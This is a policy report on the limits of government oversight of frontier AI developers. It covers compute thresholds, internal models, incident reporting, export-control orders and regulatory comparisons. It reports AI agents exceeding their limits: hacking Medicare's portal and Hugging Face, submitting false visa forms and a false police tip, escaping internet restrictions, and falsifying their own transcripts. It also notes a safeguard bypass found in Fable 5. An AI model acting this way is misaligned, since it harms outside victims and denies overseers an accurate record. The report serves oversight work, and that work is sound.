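Developers can also spread a run over several sites. The 2024 proposal defined a cluster as machines joined by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits a second, so sites with slower links between them would have counted separately. Ten sites with 20,000 H100-class chips each would each have been far below the cluster threshold. Together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 40% of full speed, or in a month if slow connections halved their output. Each site would draw about 28 megawatts, small enough to escape attention. Belfield accepts that advances in this kind of distributed training would weaken the case for regulating through compute.

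Reinforcement learning is hard to detect for another reason. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, and its developer adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. The model spends much of the time generating text, as it does when serving customers, so an outsider watching the chips or the power supply would struggle to tell the two apart. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute probably does not capture the source of a reasoning model's abilities unless lawyers interpret it quite broadly. California's law does mention reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the compute that a finished model uses to think for longer about a hard problem, even though this can make it more capable.

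Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. If a model needs just over 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one would need about half that in a year, and California's law would no longer cover it. In a little over three years, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold as well. The Commission could respond by lowering its threshold, but Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would apply only to a few companies. A regulator can't keep covering the same dangerous abilities and also regulate only a few companies, because lowering the threshold would bring in many more developers, most of them far less conspicuous than xAI.

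Models that a company uses only internally may be the biggest gap, since they can be its most capable models and have the fewest safeguards. Kwon and Casper compared how the EU's rules, the two state laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treat these models. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but they argue that this power is useless unless officials know which company to ask. The bill also bans developers from releasing a model without complying, but the ban takes effect only when the model leaves the developer's hands. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years in breach of the law, and officials would have no way to find out unless an employee told them.

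The state laws do somewhat better, because both make large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, the developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper note that officials get the summary without the test data behind it. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. In the EU, a company must submit the detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that counts as purely internal, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

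The argument that officials don't know whom to ask is stronger for obscure companies than for the handful of famous ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security found enough companies to survey in January 2024, and the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies this August. Even for a company like OpenAI or xAI, though, officials lack a list of its internal models. They can ask for one, but they would need some way to tell whether it was complete.

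Estimates based on power and chips could help here, despite their wide margins of error. Suppose a company reports a single training run of 5 × 10^25 operations for a quarter in which its data centres could have performed 2 × 10^27, or 40 times as many. There may be a good explanation, such as serving millions of customers or running many failed experiments, but the regulator can now ask the company to explain the gap and request usage logs to support its answer.

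Kwon and Casper suggest a rule that would make those logs more directly useful. A law could require a safety assessment once the total compute a company uses to run a model internally passes a set limit. They think companies would find such a limit harder to game than a definition of "extensive" use. The limit might not track risk closely, since one model can do a great deal of harmless office work while another does something dangerous in an afternoon. A government would also need access to the company's own usage records to enforce the limit, because outsiders cannot tell which model is running.

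## How does a government learn of an incident the developer has not reported?

Usage logs are also the main record of what an AI model has done to other people's computers. In incidents that came to light in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into outside systems and submitted false forms to government websites. In three of the four cases below, officials found out only because the developer searched its own logs and told them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim caught the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

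| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
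| False tip to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

### How the four incidents came out

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked Medicare's statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days later.

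On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that, for security reasons, OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track".

OpenAI might have been able to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

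OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack's effects, and again on 20 July to ask for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that an internal investigation had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly the next day.

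Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Officials had processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025. PJ Media is a partisan site and the only outlet here to give the year, but if it is right, the department did not know about those 19 applications for almost 14 months.

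Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). They then found it in their records, where a filter had marked it as spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable".

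### Why a deadline would have helped only a little

Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the developer knew anything had happened. OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare breach 84 days after the break-in, and 55 of those days had passed by the date its staff are known to have recorded it. In the Philadelphia case, the comparable figure was 72 of 81 days. A law requiring companies to give notice within three days of discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward to mid-August, still eight weeks after the break-in.

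Faster detection would help more. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors training in real time. It had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The discoveries also depended on one victim, Hugging Face, noticing that it had been attacked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its own review the same month, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face's alarms had failed, officials in Canberra and Philadelphia might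 still not know about the incidents. However, OpenAI had started an internal investigation by 19 July and might have traced the attack without help.

No government could have run these searches without the companies' logs, and few could have afforded to even with them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts it scanned for closer review.

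### What Brussels asked in November

The European Commission has had similar trouble even with a reporting law in force. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

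Commissioner Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture. ECO reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. To the extent that this is true, heavier fines for concealment won't produce many more reports, though they might persuade companies to spend more on looking for incidents.

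Companies can also know about an incident and decide they needn't report it. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, although it did report the Hugging Face attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident.

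### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers incidents that begin in a laboratory test, but a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports both views, citing Euronews.

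LawAI offers the Commission a narrower argument, based on a released model's part in the Hugging Face attack. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI says it didn't intend to release. But the attack also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, days before the break-in. The Act covers incidents to which a model "directly or indirectly leads", so Sol's involvement may have been enough to make the whole attack reportable, including what the internal model did. This argument fails if every model involved is internal, as the one in the Medicare portal was.

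The definition of a serious incident is also a problem, because legislators wrote it for AI systems such as medical devices and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

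### What the laws require

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The Act's four kinds of harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Stolen weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt; catastrophic harm; deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
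| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's.

California's definition of a reportable incident is the larger problem. Nobody was hurt in any of the four incidents, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report of the Medicare breach, the visa applications or the false tip. It's less clear whether the law required one for the Hugging Face attack, because some agents falsified their own transcripts, which looks like deception. Even then, the developer would have to judge whether the behaviour had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI notes that even a required report can be very brief. The developer has to describe the incident in "short and plain" terms, say when it happened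 and why the law covers it, and mention any connection with a model's internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services can't use SB 53 to demand a follow-up.

California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI also wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement, a company that doesn't check its logs could fail to discover an incident, and the reporting deadline would never start.

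The White House tried to impose a reporting duty by announcement. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that Trump had just set up, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to an Axios report cited in Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

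Companies may well comply, since they have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the White House, and Anthropic had already briefed it on the cases involving government agencies. But a company that stayed silent would not have broken any rule the statement identified. None of the deadlines that officials announced on 3 December for the Accord's signatories concerned incident reports. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand reports on training, might give a president a legal basis to demand incident reports too.

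### Channels that bypass management

**Victims** can report an attack without the developer's help if they notice it. Hugging Face did, and it used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. It then switched to an open-weight Chinese model. Few organisations could do this. Services Australia didn't notice its intruder, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Even Hugging Face couldn't identify whose model had attacked it, so the police wouldn't have known which company's logs to ask for.

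**Whistleblowers** know which company is involved. Somebody at OpenAI saw the alert on 27 June and could in principle have called a regulator. The AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

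These protections are narrow. California's apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the Medicare breach during other work might have to rely on general employment law. The breach was also far from catastrophic, and keeping quiet about it probably didn't violate SB 53. The published accounts don't credit an employee with revealing any of the four incidents. For several weeks, there may have been no employee who could report the Medicare breach, because nobody had yet read the logs.

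**Outside researchers** can examine what the company lets them see. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert on 27 June. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. An employee with doubts could raise them with METR without going to a regulator. But the agreement lasts eight weeks, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

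Researchers can also collect known cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. An official could use such a list to decide what to ask a company about, but it can't include undocumented incidents.

**Other governments** may have received a report that the company didn't send to the affected country. The AI Act lets EU regulators share some of what they learn with their American counterparts, and California can pass incident reports to the federal government, though its power to share them with other states is doubtful. Australia might have benefited from a similar arrangement if OpenAI had told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach in August. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach to the office.

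## Can a government make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model?

Once officials know that a model is dangerous, they can demand that its developer stop offering it in their country, restrict who may use it, delay its release, or change how it behaves. Officials need little technical knowledge to ban a model, because they can order the company to stop offering it without knowing how it works, and can check the result by trying to log in. But they need the developer's engineers to change how it behaves.

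Governments have tried all four. Several of the examples below involve Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026.

| Demand | What the state needs from the developer | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering the service here | A block on users by location | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Offline in Italy for four weeks |
| Restrict who may use it | Checks on who the users are | US and Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | Offline for everyone until 1 July |
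| Delay a release | Notice of the launch, and agreement to wait if no law compels it | US requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic wouldn't pause; OpenAI began with a small group |
| Change the model's behaviour | Engineers with access to the model | US and Fable 5, June 2026 | A new filter in under three weeks |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. A fault ten days earlier had also shown some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access there.

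In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a screen asking users to confirm their age. These were all changes to the website and the accounts. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them. OpenAI said that this was technically impossible for the time being, and the Garante let ChatGPT return with only an offer to delete such information on request.

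A regulator in a country with no frontier developer took the world's best-known AI product offline with a brief order. It got the changes that a web team could make in a month, but it had no way to get the one change that depended on the model, or to check OpenAI's claim that this change was impossible.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government started with a request. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Another company then told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

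On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, with penalties for disobeying. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for every customer.

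The order accounts for Fable 5's entire suspension. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some Mythos users regained access sooner, because on 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted American organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

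It's also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Canada sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown, a law firm, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch. The export rules let companies share a finished program with foreigners in the United States even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it.

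No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A government can thus keep a model offline for a few weeks, even on doubtful authority, if the developer complies before disputing it.

### How the restriction ended

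Commerce could stop access with just a letter, but it needed Anthropic's engineers to make Fable acceptable again. They trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in question more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

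The two sides never agreed in public on how serious the problem had been. Anthropic says that the technique Amazon researchers had found exposed only routine abilities, and that every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason for the order, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If so, the government mainly wanted more time. It had failed to delay the release by asking, so it used a restriction on foreigners to get much the same result.

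The controls ended with a bargain. According to Commerce's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. The AZB is a minor outlet and the only source here for this, but Commerce could presumably have reimposed the requirement with another letter even without reserving the right.

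On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers, but OpenAI complied. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market after failing to persuade it to wait. Anthropic had already given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials on the risks, so HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the American review of new models really is.

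Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that is set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, having just lost access to its own product. But the process would also help officials, because a clear law would hold up better in court than a letter that relies on a strained reading of "export".

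### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions. From autumn 2025 it wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't technically enforce them on the government's version of Claude or see how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon therefore mainly needed Anthropic to agree to new contract terms.

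On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work.

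Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

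The appeals court in Washington, D.C., by contrast, left the second designation in place. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted by MeriTalk). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse military tasks. The company's motives didn't matter under the statute in this case.

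That fear fits poorly with the California record, in which the government accepted that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But the company could still build refusals into a later version. The Pentagon may therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and may stop contractors from using it in defence work, though other agencies can use it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading would cover practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018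 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

So far the Pentagon has lost a supplier without changing the supplier's terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a company to hand over a model on terms it rejects. The dispute could still affect safety rules, because if a department can blacklist a company over the limits in its models, developers that want government contracts have a reason to build in fewer. They might leave out some that a safety regulator would want.

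### Pauses that the companies chose

Some of the year's broadest interruptions to AI development happened without a government order. In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

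After an agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, OpenAI paused the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests.

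Probably no Western government could have ordered the training pauses. California's and New York's laws include no power to stop a training run, and Congress hasn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act. Export law comes closest to providing that power. The 12 June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar letter about an unreleased model could keep a large part of a company's staff away from the model. Such an order would badly disrupt the work without formally stopping it.

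The shelved release is different because the EU can keep a model off its own market. But to do so, the Commission would have needed to know what OpenAI's internal tests had found and to act within days. Companies can pause quickly because they see their own logs first and don't have to prove anything to a court. They can also resume when they like. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its new safeguards, and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

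### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission the clearest corrective powers of any government discussed here. It can tell a provider to:

- comply with the Act's general duties for model providers
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it

Under the article, the Commission "may request" these measures, but a developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for refusing access to a model.

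The Commission can require a company to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation. It appears not to have ordered any evaluations yet, which would mean it hasn't used this power either. An order to reduce risks would also leave most of the design of the measures to the company.

The Act also allows a settlement. If a provider offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and close the matter. This resembles the deal that lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, except that the legal basis is clear and the Commission can fine the provider for breaking its commitment.

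### When a fine deters

A simple condition shows how much work a fine can do. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × fine ≥ gain from breaking the rule

A developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3% of that, or $1.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a 25% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $300 million, so the threat deters any breach that would earn it less than that.

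Whether the fine is large enough to deter a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a required safety test lets it launch a new model two weeks early, and the model brings in $20 million of profit a day, the company gains $280 million. That is less than the fine, so the company should obey. If it can launch three weeks early, it gains $420 million, which is more than the fine, so the fine no longer deters it. The table compares the EU's maximum fine with a $1 million fine, which is California's maximum for each violation and New York's for a first violation.

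| Chance of detection | Gain deterred by a $1.2 billion fine | Gain deterred by a $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 million | $50,000 |
| 25% | $300 million | $250,000 |
| 50% | $600 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | $1.2 billion | $1 million |

By this measure, the state fines hardly matter to a company of that size, even if it's certain to be caught. Companies may still obey state law because they fear bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter rules later, which the formula doesn't include.

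The EU figures are also too optimistic in one respect, because the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum fine for a first offence. If the company expects to pay half, the largest gain the fine deters falls from $300 million to $150 million. The threat of a recall strengthens deterrence. If the Commission can take away the whole gain as well as impose the maximum fine, a 25% chance of detection deters gains of up to $400 million (a quarter of the $1.6 billion in fine and gain that the company risks losing). In practice a recall would recover only part of the gain, since the company would keep what it had already earned.

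The chance of detection varies greatly between rules. If a company openly refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission will notice, so the company has to weigh the full $1.2 billion fine against what it would lose by obeying. If it skips a safety assessment for a model that only its staff use, the chance of detection may be 5% or lower. Raising that chance from 5% to 25% would have the same effect on the company's calculation as raising the fine fivefold, to 15% of turnover, and legislators would probably agree to it more easily.

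### Threats to leave a market

Companies can respond to a strict rule by leaving the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. If a company with $40 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in Europe at a 25% profit margin, leaving altogether would lose it $2 billion a year in profit. That is more than the maximum fine, so the company should leave only if complying would cost it more than $2 billion a year.

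Withholding a single product costs a developer much less than leaving a market, so that threat is more believable. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. European security agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos for defence, but went without it for months because Anthropic initially decided not to release it in Europe. A country loses little without a chatbot feature, but lacking a tool that finds flaws in its hospitals' computers could be serious, particularly if attackers elsewhere get something similar.

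### Trade retaliation

The developer's home government may also take its side. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American companies. Neither dispute was about model safety, but a government planning to recall an American model would have to consider possible trade retaliation against its car makers and farmers, as well as the effect on its AI users.

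The 12 June order also showed that a country's access to a model can depend on a foreign government. Customers in Europe, Asia and Australia lost Fable 5 overnight because of a disagreement between the US government and an American company, and their own governments had no say in the order or its end. A country that runs its public services on American models could lose them the same way, and its regulators may hesitate to start a dispute that could cut off access.

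### Governments as customers

A government that uses a model also disrupts its own work when it restricts that model. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, he gave some, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company they were "very close", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By August officials were discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic, which they had called a threat. Commerce's first exemption from the export order also went to organisations that protect American infrastructure, which suggests the government couldn't keep the model from them for long.

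This dependence didn't stop the government from acting. It banned Claude while already using it for classified work, and it restricted Mythos while it was worried about cyberattacks. Relying on a model seems to make officials ease restrictions sooner, more than it makes them reluctant to impose restrictions in the first place.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on servers it controlled or rented. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would achieve far less. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came close to testing this in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights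 and run the model themselves.

A regulator can make such a model harder to get by ordering websites in its territory to remove the files and forbidding cloud companies and app makers to offer the model to customers. That would reduce ordinary use considerably. It wouldn't hinder a criminal group that had already saved a copy, and the developer couldn't make that group switch to a safer version.

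A government has to act on an open-weight model before the developer publishes it, while a delay or a required change can still affect every copy. Neither the United States nor the EU has a general rule requiring developers to get permission first.

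## What happened when regulators of other technologies depended on the firms they regulated?

American drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine, and the officials who grant it rely on trials that the companies run. Regulators of cars, aircraft and banks have also depended for decades on knowledge inside the firms. Researchers can therefore measure the results, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI.

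| Case | Who wrote the rule | What the regulator couldn't see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, from 1970 | Congress, over carmakers' objections | How clean the companies could make their cars | Cuts of about 95%, five or six years late |
| Volkswagen diesels, to 2015 | US and Californian regulators | Software that recognised the laboratory test | Outside researchers measured the excess on the road |
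| Boeing 737 MAX | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with Boeing staff checking much of the compliance | How a new flight-control system could fail | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
| German banks, from 2007 | A committee of bank supervisors from many countries | Whether banks' own risk estimates were too low | Banks underestimated defaults |
| Medicines | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Trials, except through the company's data | Companies hand over the data because they can't sell without approval |

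### Cars and the 90% cut

By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Carmakers didn't fit it to new cars, according to Live Science. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled.

Congress then set limits itself in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the rules allowed for 1970 models. No car on sale could meet this standard. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) call a standard "technology forcing" if companies can't meet it with existing technology. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of such warnings from the time, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford calling the bill "a threat to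 the entire American economy and to every person in America".

In case it had asked for too much, Congress also let carmakers apply to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension. To get one, a carmaker had to show, among other things, that the technology wasn't available. Five companies applied in spring 1972, and the EPA had 60 days to decide.

The agency had few measurements of its own, so it subpoenaed eight other carmakers and the companies that made catalysts. This produced data on 500 test cars, only one of which had met both limits. None had been on the road for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required a car to stay clean. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, complained that companies often sent results without adequately describing the car, its controls or the purpose of the test. His staff filled the gap with a prediction:

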